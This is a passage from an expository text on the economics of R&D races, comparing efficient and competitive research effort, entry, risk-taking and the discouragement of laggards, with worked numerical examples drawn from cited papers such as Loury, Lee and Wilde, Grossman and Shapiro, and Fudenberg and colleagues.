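Suppose that g = 1, s = 0.5, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. An authority that considered only the immediate benefit would switch back at a belief of 0.5. A single authority that also counted future benefits would continue down to 0.083, and two cooperating authorities would continue down to 0.045. The second authority lowers the threshold because one success would help twice as many patients. Keller and colleagues note that even the best plan sometimes abandons a drug that works.

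### Good news from the other laboratory

The first milestone brings a firm closer to the technology and may also settle whether the technology is possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a rival's intermediate success puts a firm behind but also shows it that the project may be easier than it had thought.

The first success is good news for a planner, but it could raise or lower the laggard's efficient effort. Suppose that in the two-step example without sharing, the first success proves the technology possible. The laggard should then work at 0.081, as before. If the planner had been confident that the technology was possible, both developers were working at nearly 0.210, so the laggard should slow down. If the planner's belief that it was possible had fallen below about a quarter, both were working at less than 0.081, so the laggard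 should speed up even though it is now behind.

Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures, provides an example of such news. Physicists had thought it impossible at 35 degrees above absolute zero until Bednorz and Müller announced it in a ceramic in 1986, according to *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019). Others concluded that still higher temperatures were feasible, and hundreds of scientists joined the research after a conference on a material that worked at around 90 degrees. Some of this was surely a race for fame and patents, so the rush doesn't show that a planner would have assigned so many people.

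Dosis and Muthoo also derive how long a planner should persist with a two-stage project. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q if the technology is possible, and the finished product is worth v. After a first success, the planner keeps trying until it has a second, which costs c/q on average. The first success is therefore worth v − c/q, and the planner should stop when its belief falls to

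c / (q(v − c/q)).

With v = 1, q = 0.1 and c = 0.02, the planner gives up when the probability that the technology is possible falls below 0.25, compared with 0.20 if one success were enough. A planner who starts with a probability of 0.9 would give up after 32 failures in a row, and would mistakenly do so in about 3% of the cases where the technology is possible.

This planner never runs more than one laboratory. Dosis and Muthoo assume that attempts have a constant cost and that delay does no harm, so it is always better to wait for one result before paying for another attempt. They say that an impatient planner would use both laboratories. Convex costs, as in the running example, are another reason to use both.

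### When results take time to arrive

So far, the planner has learned at once whether an effort succeeded. In Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), *Racing with a rearview mirror*, the result of each investment arrives only after a fixed lag. Such lags can be long. The paper cites an estimate that the median time from a new drug's first human trial to its approval is 7.3 years. During the lag, a new investment could be wasted, because an earlier one may already have succeeded without anyone knowing.

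In their model, investors arrive one after another, and each can invest once, up to one unit. A unit costs α and, if the technology is possible, produces successes at rate λ. The first success pays 1 and ends the race. The planner's counterpart is a funding agency that sets everyone's investment and collects the payoff. Investing is worthwhile for the agency or a lone investor only if the belief that the technology is possible exceeds (α/λ)e^(rΔ), where Δ is the lag. A longer lag raises this threshold because it postpones the payoff.

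Without a lag, the agency has everyone invest fully until the belief reaches the threshold, and then stops permanently. With any lag, however short, efficient investment must fall and later rise. At the start no results are outstanding, so the agency invests fully. As unresolved attempts accumulate, the next one is more likely to be redundant, so the agency cuts back. When the early attempts turn out to have failed, fewer are outstanding and investment becomes more attractive, even though the failures have lowered the belief.

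Klein and colleagues prove that investment must come in waves by ruling out every plan in which it only declines. If the agency planned to stop for good on a certain date, it could do better by moving a little investment from just before that date to one lag later, because it would then make that investment only if the attempts outstanding at the stopping date had failed. A decline that goes on forever can't be efficient either, because low investment now reduces the risk of duplication later, which makes it efficient to invest more then. The proof doesn't establish how large or frequent the waves are.

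Investment can swing even more sharply when investors act alone. Klein and colleagues give an example with α = 0.2, λ = 0.7, a discount rate of 0.001 and a lag of one year. If the initial belief is 0.4, their formulas imply that everyone invests fully for 0.48 years and then nobody invests until the first results arrive. Someone considering investing during this break has seen no failures, but knows that many earlier attempts might succeed first. Investment resumes after a year at 40% of the maximum, falls to 32% and stops again. Each later wave starts one year after the previous one and is smaller. If the initial belief is 0.9, there are no breaks, and investors invest the maximum for 3.7 years, then gradually invest less.

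If no success ever comes, the agency and the independent investors eventually invest the same total amount, and only the timing is inefficient. In the example with a belief of 0.4, about two thirds of all the investment happens in the first 0.48 years. An investor has only one opportunity, so it can't wait for earlier results before committing its money, whereas the agency can hold money back for later. After the initial phase, investors expect only to break even, so their later investments add nothing to total value.

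When the lag is zero, the equilibrium is efficient, unlike in the running example, because the costs take a different form. With a constant cost and an upper limit on each investment, the agency and independent investors both invest the maximum until the same threshold, so business stealing cannot increase investment further.

The breaks depend on these linear costs. With convex costs, Klein and colleagues find that independent investors never stop investing completely, and that their investment rises and falls only for lags of intermediate length. If the exact length of the lag is unknown, breaks still occur when it is likely to be long enough, but each is shorter than the last and they eventually cease. If investors can choose when to invest, and the lag is long enough, they invest in bursts one lag apart. Klein and colleagues offer these patterns as an explanation for the uneven research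 spending of real firms, but there could also be simpler reasons, such as a fixed cost each time a firm changes its spending.

### Accumulated knowledge and deadlines

Past effort can matter even when it hasn't produced a milestone. In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's arrival rate depends partly on its current effort and partly on its stock of knowledge, which grows with effort and may decay as staff leave. The stock could represent experiments still in progress, such as bacterial cultures that take time to grow. Effort then might bring success today, and it also raises the chance of success later. In Doraszelski's numerical solutions, firms tend to reduce their effort as their knowledge grows.

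A planner has the same reason to reduce effort. Suppose the accumulated knowledge in the running example alone produces an arrival rate of 0.3 a year, and further knowledge would add nothing. The race is then worth more at any level of effort, so there is less to gain from ending it today, and each developer's efficient effort falls from 0.270 to 0.174. Earlier in the race, when new knowledge is still useful, the planner would have the developers exert more effort than their immediate chance of success justifies.

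Efficient effort rises as a deadline approaches. If the breakthrough in the running example is worthless after the deadline, the continuation value V falls towards zero as time runs out, so the gain from success, W − V, rises towards the full social value. Efficient effort is 0.284 each with five years left, 0.381 with two years, 0.520 with one year and 1 at the last moment. Scherer's schedule of research projects also rose towards its deadline.

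## How much effort do rivals choose, and why does it differ?

Suppose now that each developer chooses its own effort. Developer 1's continuation value U₁ satisfies an asset equation like the planner's:

rU₁ = x₁(v − U₁) − x₂U₁ − c(x₁).

If developer 1 succeeds, it exchanges its place in the race, worth U₁, for the prize. If the rival succeeds, developer 1 loses its place and gets nothing, so the rival's effort reduces the right-hand side as a cost would.

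### Marginal cost equals v − U

Success brings in v but ends a race that was worth U₁ to developer 1. By the same reasoning as for the planner, the developer adds effort until

c′(x₁) = v − U₁.

Vickers derives the same condition for a general cost function. The planner's condition was c′(x₁) = W − V. Both conditions subtract the value of the unfinished race from the value of success, but the planner counts what the race is worth to everyone, while the developer counts only what the race is worth to itself.

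In the running example marginal cost equals effort, so each of the two identical developers chooses x = 1 − U. Putting this into the asset equation gives

1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0,

and the positive solution is x = 0.696. The planner would choose 0.270, so the effort gap is 0.426. The rivals make the breakthrough after 0.72 years on average instead of 1.85, and together they spend 0.484 a year instead of 0.073. With discounting, the earlier date is worth an extra 0.089 and costs an extra 0.211.

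Doraszelski proves that a race of this form has exactly one equilibrium in which both firms make the same effort. In the case mentioned earlier, with a prize of 0.23 and a discount rate of 0.05, that effort is 0.1667, about twice the joint optimum of 0.0853. The firms finish in three years on average, compared with almost six at the joint optimum.

### What the winner takes from its rival

In equilibrium, each developer's place in the race is worth 0.304, so the whole race is worth 0.608. If developer 1 succeeds, it gains 1 − 0.304, or 0.696. The two developers together gain only 1 − 0.608, or 0.392, because the rival loses the 0.304 its place was worth. When the prize equals the social value, business stealing makes the private gain from success exceed the social gain by exactly the rival's continuation value.

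For a planner who took over at these efforts, the last unit of effort would cost 0.696 and bring in 0.392, so the planner would reduce effort. As effort falls, the race becomes more valuable, so success adds even less. The planner stops at 0.270, when the race is worth 0.730. The effort gap of 0.426 is therefore the rival's continuation value in equilibrium, 0.304, plus the 0.122 by which the planner raises the value of the race.

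The developers would both be better off at the efficient efforts, but neither would keep to them voluntarily. If the rival's effort is y, developer 1's best reply in the example is

x₁ = −(r + y) + √((r + y)² + 2(r + y)).

If the rival chooses effort y = 0.270, developer 1's best reply is 0.567. Switching to that effort raises developer 1's expected value from 0.365 to 0.433 and lowers the rival's from 0.365 to 0.249. The rival's best reply to 0.567 is 0.667, to which developer 1 would reply with 0.690, and so on until both reach 0.696. The developers in the model choose simultaneously, but this sequence shows why an agreement to go slowly would need enforcement.

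A faster rival makes developer 1 work harder because it lowers the payoff developer 1 can expect if the race continues. Doraszelski shows that a firm responds to a faster rival with more effort whenever losing is worse for the firm than staying in the race, which is always true when the loser gets nothing.

Impatience affects rivals' effort much less than the planner's. Lowering the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces efficient effort from 0.270 to 0.095, but equilibrium effort only from 0.696 to 0.670, because a rival still wants to win. The stakes affect rivals' effort more than the planner's. Doubling both the prize and the social value raises efficient effort to 0.400 and equilibrium effort to 1.364.

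A deadline gradually removes the gap between the rivals' effort and the planner's. Vickers solves the rivals' problem when the prize is worthless after a fixed date. In the running example, with two years left, each rival chooses an effort of 0.717, while the planner would choose 0.381. With one year left, the figures are 0.769 and 0.520, and at the last moment both are 1. The gap closes because the rival's continuation value falls to zero as the deadline approaches, which leaves less for a winner to take from it.

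### Adding more rivals

With n identical developers and this cost function, Vickers finds an equilibrium effort of

x = ((n − 1)v − r + √((n − 1)²v² + 2nrv + r²)) / (2n − 1).

| Developers | Equilibrium effort of each | Efficient effort of each | Effort gap | Value of one place in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.270 | 0.426 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.227 | 0.582 | 0.191 |
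| 5 | 0.892 | 0.181 | 0.711 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.132 | 0.816 | 0.052 |

A lone developer has no rival to take anything from, so its effort is efficient. As others join, equilibrium effort rises and efficient effort falls. Another developer makes the race as a whole more valuable, which reduces the developers' joint gain from finishing today, but it makes each rival's own place in the race less valuable, which increases that rival's gain from finishing today. With ten rivals, a place is worth almost nothing, so each developer works nearly as hard as if the full prize were at stake every day.

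### Paying at the start or along the way

In Loury's model, by contrast, each firm invests less when another joins a race between two or more identical firms, though total effort still rises and the first breakthrough comes sooner. Firms commit their whole budgets at the start, so each pays the same amount for its arrival rate however long the race lasts. For any given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal because it ignores how its speed reduces the others' profits.

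In Lee and Wilde's version, where firms pay a running cost, each firm instead works harder as the number of firms grows, as in the running example. Each firm still puts in too much effort, as Loury found.

To compare the two models, suppose that each developer in the example pays x²/2 once, at the start, instead of every year. With two rivals, each then chooses an effort of 0.498, although the efficient effort is 0.260. With three, each chooses 0.463, although the efficient effort is 0.201. The next table compares the equilibria under the two kinds of cost. For the running cost, it shows spending as the expected discounted total.

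| Developers | Lump sum: effort of each | Lump sum: spending of each | Running cost: effort of each | Running cost: spending of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.358 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.124 | 0.696 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.107 | 0.809 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.077 | 0.892 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.296 | 0.044 | 0.948 | 0.047 |

The difference is like that between buying a machine and renting it by the day. More rivals make the race shorter. A developer that rents then pays for fewer days, so its costs fall in the same proportion as its chance of success. The extra rival's only other effect is to make a place in the race worth less, which leads the developer to work harder. A developer that has bought the machine pays the full price no matter how soon a rival makes it useless.

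Both effects appear when a third developer joins two who have each bought an effort of 0.498. Before discovery, and ignoring the money already spent, the value of each developer's place in the race falls from 0.454 to 0.312, so the gain from success rises from 0.546 to 0.688. But the expected time for which a unit of effort is in use falls from 0.91 to 0.63 discounted years. The value of the last unit is the gain multiplied by this time, and it falls from 0.498 to 0.431. That unit still costs 0.498, so each developer would want a smaller programme.

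The lump-sum column rises between one developer and two, which is consistent with Loury's model. In that model, a firm invests more when rivalry increases if its own arrival rate exceeds the sum of its rivals' rates and the discount rate, and otherwise it invests less. A lone developer with an arrival rate of 0.4 meets the condition for investing more. With two or more identical firms, no firm's rate can exceed its rivals' combined rate, so each invests less as rivalry increases further.

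Kamien and Schwartz described Lee and Wilde's result as the opposite of Loury's. Vickers calls this somewhat misleading, because it compares a single payment with a payment per year. Following Reinganum, he points out that with more rivals, a firm's expected total spending may also fall under a running cost, since the race ends sooner. In the example, each firm's expected spending falls from 0.162 with two developers to 0.130 with three, even though effort rises.

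Real laboratories have both kinds of cost, because they buy equipment that they may be unable to resell and pay researchers for as long as the project lasts. Vickers combines the two in one model and finds that, even after some simplification, more rivals could raise or lower each firm's spending of both kinds. The theory therefore gives no general answer to whether more rivals make each firm work harder. In the two simple models, however, each firm works too hard at any fixed number of rivals.

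### Too many laboratories

So far the number of developers has been fixed. If anyone may enter, a new developer considers only whether its own expected payoff from the race exceeds the set-up cost. In the running example, the planner wanted two laboratories when that cost was 0.05, but free entry brings in ten developers. The tenth expects a payoff of 0.052 before the set-up cost and enters, while an eleventh would expect 0.047 and stays out. After set-up costs, the ten developers together expect only about 0.02.

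Most of what an entrant gains comes from the developers already in the race. When a second developer joins the first, it expects 0.304, but the first developer's value drops from 0.642 to 0.304, so the total falls by 0.034 even if entry is free. A planner who could limit the number of developers but not control their efforts would therefore allow only one. This conclusion depends on patience. At a discount rate of 0.2, two rivals are worth 0.562 together and a lone developer 0.537, so a second laboratory would be worth having if it were cheap enough.

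*On the Direction of Innovation* gives the general reason why patent races attract too many entrants. Researchers keep entering until the average value of a place in the race falls to the cost of entering. If each new researcher adds less to the chance of discovery than the one before, the last entrant adds less than the average, so some entrants cost society more than they contribute.

Loury finds the same excess in his lump-sum model. If returns to research diminish from the first dollar and there is no set-up cost, expected profits stay positive and firms enter without limit. If small laboratories have increasing returns, a finite number of firms enter, but still more than is socially optimal. Their laboratories are also too small to be fully productive, which economists call excess capacity.

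In the lump-sum version of the example, with the same set-up cost of 0.05, ten developers again enter, while the planner would choose two. A developer that chooses effort x spends 0.05 + x²/2 at the start. The cost per unit of arrival rate is lowest at an effort of 0.316, but the ten entrants each choose 0.296, so merging some of them could produce the same total effort for less money.

Free entry has the opposite effect on laboratory size in Lee and Wilde's model. Each firm's place in the race is worth only its setup cost, so the firm has little to lose if the race ends, and it works beyond the level at which running costs per unit of effort are lowest. Too many firms still enter. Loury's conclusions about too much effort and too much entry therefore hold under both kinds of cost, but his conclusions about crowding and excess capacity depend on firms paying at the start.

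Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also study the number of independent laboratories, and find that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum. As Vickers explains, they simplify the lump-sum race by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the combined arrival rate. With free entry, every laboratory then has the efficient size, so any remaining inefficiency comes from having too many or too few laboratories.

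Vickers reports that the market may set up more or fewer laboratories than a planner would. In the simplified model, it can set up too few only if the prize is smaller than the social value. When the prize equals the social value, the market always sets up too many.

All these results assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. Vickers finds that as the firms' luck becomes more correlated, fewer firms take part, and effort rises only under some conditions.

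### Speed and risk

A firm also chooses between safe and risky ways of reaching the same breakthrough. Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that firms in a market may do research too fast while taking too little risk.

A firm can be too cautious. For example, suppose a firm can finish in exactly one year, and its rival is equally likely to finish at any time between one and three years from now. The firm could switch, at no extra cost, to a method that is equally likely to take six months or eighteen months. If the discount rate is 0.1, the safe method guarantees the firm a prize worth 0.905 today. The risky method is worth only 0.798 to the firm, because the rival may finish before the eighteen months are over.

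The planner prefers the risky method, which has an expected social value of 0.909, compared with 0.905 for the safe one. If the risky method goes well, everyone has the technology six months sooner. If it goes badly, the rival may still provide the technology in less than eighteen months, which limits the delay. The firm refuses the gamble because it would lose the entire prize if the rival won, even though society would lose only a few months.

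By contrast, a firm that expects to finish just after its rival gets nothing by continuing as planned, so it may accept a gamble that makes its average finish date later. Competition can therefore produce too little risk or too much, depending on the dates and methods available.

### Choosing the whole distribution of dates

In Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms choose speed and risk together. Each firm can choose any probability distribution of breakthrough times, including one with some chance of never succeeding. For example, a firm could make success likely in the first year and unlikely afterwards, or concentrate its chances around year five. In the exponential model, a firm chooses only one number, which fixes its chance of success at every date.

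Let F(t) be the chance that a firm has succeeded by date t. The firm's cost is a convex function of the whole of F. In one version, the firm pays for its chance of success by each possible deadline, and raising that chance by a given amount costs more when it is already high. Making success more likely in the first year then also adds to the costs for all later deadlines, because a firm that has succeeded by year one has also succeeded by year two.

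Suppose there are n firms, the first to succeed gets a prize of 1, and everyone discounts at rate r. If the rivals all use F, a firm that succeeds at date t gets an expected benefit of

B(t) = e^(−rt)(1 − F(t))^(n−1),

which is the discounted prize times the chance that no rival has succeeded yet. The planner counts only how much sooner society gets the technology than it would have from the other firms. This benefit is

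P(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ r e^(−rs)(1 − F(s))^(n−1) ds.

If a firm faces one rival working at a constant effort of 0.696, a success after exactly one year is worth 0.451 to the firm but only 0.057 to the planner. The difference, 0.394, is the expected value of the breakthroughs the rival would have made later.

The same difference appears if the firm succeeds one day sooner. If the rival has not already succeeded, the firm and the planner both gain a day's interest on the prize. The firm also gains the prize itself if the rival would have succeeded on that day. With a discount rate of 0.1 and an arrival rate of 0.696 for the rival, the firm values the day about eight times as highly as the planner does.

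Whitmeyer proves that if F is the distribution that each firm uses in a symmetric equilibrium and G is the one the planner would give to every firm, then

F(t) ≥ G(t) at every date t.

Competing firms are therefore at least as likely as the planner's firms to have succeeded by any given date. Economists call their success date stochastically earlier. This is a stronger result than an earlier average date, because firms could succeed sooner on average and still be less likely to finish within, say, ten years.

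The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the planner's firms were more likely than competing firms to have succeeded by some deadlines. At those deadlines, a competing firm's rivals would be less likely to have finished than the planner's firms, so it would gain more than the planner from a higher chance of success, even without counting the prizes it might take from rivals. Its marginal cost would be no higher, since its chance of success would be lower. If the higher chance were worthwhile for the planner, it would be worthwhile for the competing firm too, so F could not be an equilibrium.

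The proof's assumptions about cost are fairly mild. Raising the chance of success by a deadline must not become cheaper overall as that chance rises, and immediate success must cost more than the prize is worth. The assumption that the prize equals the social value matters much more. If society gained many times as much as the winner, the planner's benefit would rise by the same factor and could exceed the firm's, so the proof would fail. The proof also requires that the loser get nothing and that the firms' luck be independent.

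In Whitmeyer's model, a firm's cost depends only on the distribution it chooses and doesn't fall if a rival succeeds early. This is closer to Loury's lump sum than to Lee and Wilde's running cost, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the running example. The example has the same result, though, because a developer with an arrival rate of 0.696 is more likely to have succeeded by any date than one with a rate of 0.270.

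Whitmeyer's planner must also give every firm the same distribution, which can greatly reduce the value the planner achieves. Suppose each of two laboratories can either finish in exactly one year, at a cost of 0.3, or do nothing. A planner who could treat them differently would use one and leave the other idle, for a value of 0.605. If both must follow the same rule and randomize independently, the planner does best by having each go ahead with probability 0.668. The value is then only 0.404, because sometimes both do the work and sometimes neither does. In the running example, the restriction does not reduce the planner's value, because equal shares are efficient.

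## How does the gap change when one rival pulls ahead?

Nobody is ever ahead in a one-step race, so identical rivals always make the same effort. In the two-step race, a developer pulls ahead by making the first breakthrough before its rival does. Each developer needs two breakthroughs in sequence, can't use its rival's first result, and wins the whole prize of 1 if it finishes first. Grossman and Shapiro solve a more general version, with any convex cost and a fixed cost for staying in the race.

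### Solving the race backwards

When both developers have one step left, the race is the same as in the original example. Each makes an effort of 0.696, and its place in the race is worth 0.304.

Now suppose that only one developer has the first result. Let U_L be the value of the leader's place and U_F the value of the laggard's. If the leader succeeds, it wins the prize and gains 1 − U_L. If the laggard succeeds, it only draws level, so it gains 0.304 − U_F. Marginal cost equals effort in the example, so these gains are also the efforts. Each developer also has to allow for the other's success, which would cost the leader U_L − 0.304 and the laggard everything. The two asset equations are

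0.1 × U_L = (1 − U_L)²/2 − (0.304 − U_F)(U_L − 0.304),

0.1 × U_F = (0.304 − U_F)²/2 − (1 − U_L)U_F,

and the solution is U_L = 0.531 and U_F = 0.055. At the start, then, the developers compete to have a place worth 0.531 instead of one worth 0.055. The same steps give an effort of 0.352 each and a place worth 0.180. The table compares these efforts with the planner's, using unrounded figures for the gaps.

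| Situation | Equilibrium effort | Efficient effort | Effort gap | Race value: rivals | Race value: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the first result | 0.352 each | 0.210 each | 0.142 each | 0.359 | 0.439 |
| One has it: leader | 0.469 | 0.351 | 0.118 | 0.586 | 0.649 |
| One has it: laggard | 0.249 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.586 | 0.649 |
| Both have it | 0.696 each | 0.270 each | 0.426 each | 0.608 | 0.730 |

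The leader works harder than the laggard both in equilibrium and in the planner's solution, so unequal effort isn't in itself a sign of waste. The rivals share the work too equally in equilibrium. The leader does 65% of the work, while the planner would have the leader do 81%.

The laggard's excess is the largest in proportion, at about three times the efficient effort, while the leader makes only a third more effort than is efficient. But the gap in total effort is largest when both developers have one step left, at 0.851, compared with 0.284 at the start and 0.286 when one developer is ahead.

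When the rival catches up, the planner has the leader reduce its effort, whereas a self-interested leader raises its effort from 0.469 to 0.696. The tie lowers the value of the leader's position from 0.531 to 0.304, so it has more to gain by winning.

### Why the laggard slows down

Economists call the laggard's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. In the example, falling behind reduces a developer's effort from 0.352 to 0.249. A success at the start would have given it a lead worth 0.531, but a success now would give it only a tie worth 0.304, and it has a 35% chance of reaching that tie before the leader finishes. The tie is worth less partly because the final stage takes so much effort. If both developers made efficient efforts after a tie, each developer's position would be worth 0.365.

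Falling behind discourages a developer, but by less than the planner wants. Equilibrium effort falls by 29%, while efficient effort falls by 61%, so the laggard's effort gap grows from 0.142 to 0.169.

To see why, we can split each developer's gain from success into the part its rival loses and the part the two gain together.

| Who succeeds | Its own gain | Rival's loss | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
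| Either, at the start | 0.352 | 0.125 | 0.227 |
| The leader | 0.469 | 0.055 | 0.414 |
| The laggard | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.022 |
| Either, when tied at the last step | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.392 |

Most of the leader's gain from completing the technology is a net gain for the two developers together, because the laggard had little to lose. About nine tenths of the laggard's gain, however, is business stealing, which comes at the leader's expense.

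### Would it be better if the laggard gave up?

If the laggard left the race, the leader would slow down to 0.358 and the race would be worth 0.642, compared with 0.586 when both continue. The laggard's effort therefore does more harm than good. Even if the laggard could draw level without effort, its departure would be better, because two tied rivals are worth only 0.608 together. The laggard's effort is useful only if somebody can restrain both developers after they draw level. The planner can do this, so a tie is worth 0.730 to it, and it keeps the laggard working a little.

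The laggard would stay in the race until the fixed cost of keeping its laboratory open reached 0.046 a year. The planner would close the laboratory at 0.004, about a twelfth of that.

The race can be worth more without the laggard even if the laggard is the better laboratory and fell behind through bad luck. If each unit of its effort adds 2 to the arrival rate instead of 1, the planner would want an effort of 0.230 from it, but in equilibrium it chooses 0.582. The race is then worth 0.552 if the laggard stays and 0.642 if it leaves, although the planner could make it worth 0.704 by keeping both laboratories. Extreme impatience reverses the result, but only slightly. At a discount rate of 1, the race is worth 0.269 with an ordinary laggard, whose effort adds 1 per unit, and 0.268 without it.

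These comparisons start after the first success. If developers know in advance that the loser of the first step will have to leave, as under an intermediate patent that excludes the laggard by law, they compete harder for that step. In the example, effort at the start would rise from 0.352 to 0.455, and most of the later saving would disappear. The value of the race at the start would rise only from 0.359 to 0.373. Grossman and Shapiro's simulations include cases where such a patent raised the firms' joint profit once one of them was ahead but lowered it at the start. The same happens in the example at a discount rate of 0.5, though the loss at the start is tiny.

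Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, let a planner choose how many stages a firm must complete before it gets the exclusive right to continue. If the firms have similar costs and paying the prize causes no economic loss, the best rule in their computations is to hold no race and choose a firm at random. In the running example, choosing one developer at random gives a value of 0.370, which is better than racing over both steps but slightly worse than racing over only the first.

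Judd and colleagues find that when firms' costs differ greatly, a longer race can be worthwhile because it tends to select the more efficient firm. Discouragement helps in this case because the less efficient firm cuts its spending once it is clearly behind. In the published version, Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2012) conclude that races are undesirable only when firms are similar, prizes cause little economic loss and the planner counts everyone's gains, not just consumers'.

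### When a small lead is enough

Laggards slow down only if they can respond to being behind. In Reinganum's model, equilibrium effort depends only on the date, so a firm would lose nothing by fixing its whole schedule on the first day. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, notes that the same is true of the model in Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981), because past spending doesn't affect the current chance of success. Reinganum warned that this result would not carry over to other distributions of success. The result fails in the two-step race, where a developer that committed to an effort of 0.352 until its first success would work harder than is in its interest whenever it fell behind.

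Fudenberg and colleagues show how strong discouragement can become when past work does count. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on how long it has been doing research, and a firm that stops can't return. The patent is valuable enough to support one firm, but not two if both continue to the end. The firm that starts second, even by a day, drops out immediately.

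If both firms continued, the one that started earlier would be the first to gain enough experience to stay in whatever its rival did. The later firm would then have to leave, and the money it had spent would be wasted. Since both firms know this, the later one can't scare the leader out, and it does best never to begin. Its chance of making the discovery first might be almost as good as the leader's, but could never become better. If the prize equals the discovery's social value, society loses nothing when the later firm stays out, compared with a race in which both continue to the end, because their joint payoff in that race would be negative.

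Fudenberg and colleagues find that competition survives where "leapfrogging" is possible, meaning that the laggard can overtake its rival and become the new favourite. This can happen when research has two stages, because a firm with less experience in the first stage may be lucky, complete it first and force the other firm out. A firm may also catch up in secret. In their third model, each firm takes zero, one or two steps in a period and sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one.

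Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps in the same period cost 3. Delay has no cost, but firms prefer the earlier of two equal payoffs. If the firms are tied with four steps to go, both take two steps in each period. They spend 12 between them, while one firm alone could finish for 4 by taking one step per period. If one firm needs three steps and the other four, both randomize. The formulas in the paper imply that the laggard gives up with probability 8/9 and otherwise takes two steps, while the leader takes one step with probability 3/7 and otherwise two. A laggard two steps behind always gives up, and the leader then finishes at one step per period.

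As firms learn of each other's moves faster, the distance from which a laggard can catch up shrinks, until the smallest lead is decisive again. A bigger prize makes firms that are tied or one step apart compete over a longer stretch of the race, which in this model mostly adds duplicated work, but a laggard two steps behind still drops out. Spending falls when the laggard is discouraged, but this can happen too late. In a long race that starts from a tie, the firms' early burst of spending uses up, on average, all the profit that a single firm would have made.

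### Who tries harder?

A laggard in the running example never gives up entirely. The same is true in many models where luck plays a part at every step, and in these models the leader usually tries harder. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by building a large enough lead. The leader makes more effort than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap narrows. The paper finds the same pattern, under certain conditions, in a race where each firm has its own distance to cover. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* finds limited laboratory support for this pattern.

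Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), a draft he later abandoned, gives a reason for the leader to make more effort that doesn't depend on its being nearer to the finish. Two players compete over shares of a fixed benefit, and they compete hardest when they are even. A laggard who catches up gains a larger share but faces harder competition in the next period, while a leader who stays ahead keeps its share and avoids that competition. Both make the same effort in the last period because no competition follows. The argument is sound for two periods, but Rasmusen wrote in his notes that the proof for longer games contains a flaw.

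A rival that takes the lead may speed up or slow down. Grossman and Shapiro describe two opposing effects. The prize is closer, which encourages effort, but the other rival has slowed down, which makes speed less urgent. Leaders sped up in most of their simulations, but slowed down in some where marginal cost rose only gently. The laggard never sped up after falling behind in the simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case in which it would.

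Laggards can try harder than leaders when the knowledge a firm has already built up raises its chance of discovery. In Doraszelski's model of knowledge accumulation, firms tend to ease off as their knowledge grows, and the firm with less knowledge eventually works harder than its rival. It may work less at first, but only if knowledge has increasing returns.

Doraszelski compares this with the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics entered in 1998, behind the public Human Genome Project, which then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera still completed a draft in 2000. The race is an example of a laggard that was not discouraged, but it is a weak test of a model with identical firms because the two competitors had different methods and backers.

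If the arrival rate in such a model rises in proportion to knowledge, only the firms' combined knowledge affects the date of discovery. The planner then has no reason to favour either firm, so their efforts should be equal. It is therefore inefficient for the laggard to work harder than the leader, even though this makes the race look more even.

### Contests made up of battles

Discouragement can also shift effort earlier without reducing it. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) studies players who fight a series of battles until one has won enough of them to take the prize. Each battle is what economists call an all-pay auction, in which the player who makes more effort wins and neither player recovers the effort. Effort decides only who wins and doesn't make the prize arrive sooner, so if effort has no other use, the efficient amount is zero and all effort is excess.

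If the players value the prize equally and single battles carry no reward, the loser of the first battle gives up and the winner takes the remaining battles without effort. Both players know this in advance, so their expected total effort in the first battle equals the full value of the prize. Looking only at the later battles would therefore overstate how much effort discouragement saves.

A small reward for each battle changes this. Suppose the final prize is worth 1 and winning a battle is worth another 0.1. Expected total effort in a battle is 1.1 when the players are tied, about 0.055 when one is a single win ahead, and 0.1 when the lead is larger. A player one win behind has only a 4.5% chance of winning the next battle, compared with 50% for a player further behind. The player one win behind can at best restore the tie, and a tied contest is worth nothing on average because the players'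 expected effort equals their expected winnings. That player therefore competes only for the 0.1, while the leader also has the final prize to defend. When the lead is larger, one battle doesn't change either player's prospects for the final prize, so both compete for the same 0.1.

Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it. Without rewards for single battles, the expected share can't exceed 100%, since a player can always stop spending. But actual spending can be much higher in an unlucky sequence of battles. Past effort is sunk, so players who keep returning to a tie may each be willing to spend almost the prize's full value again. Konrad and Kovenock show that if two players value the prize almost equally and need three wins, each may spend nearly three times its value, though this is very unlikely.

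This can also happen in the running example. The developers together spend 0.484 a year in the tied final stage. That stage has about a 6% chance of lasting more than 2.07 years, in which case they spend more on it than the prize is worth.

When effort improves a player's chances without guaranteeing victory, discouragement does reduce expected spending. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that expected total effort then stays below the prize in any contest that a finite number of battles can settle. If a player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the effort in that battle, expected total effort is 50% of the prize in a single battle and 64% in a contest to win two battles. The extra battles add effort, but they would add more if losing the first battle did not discourage the loser.

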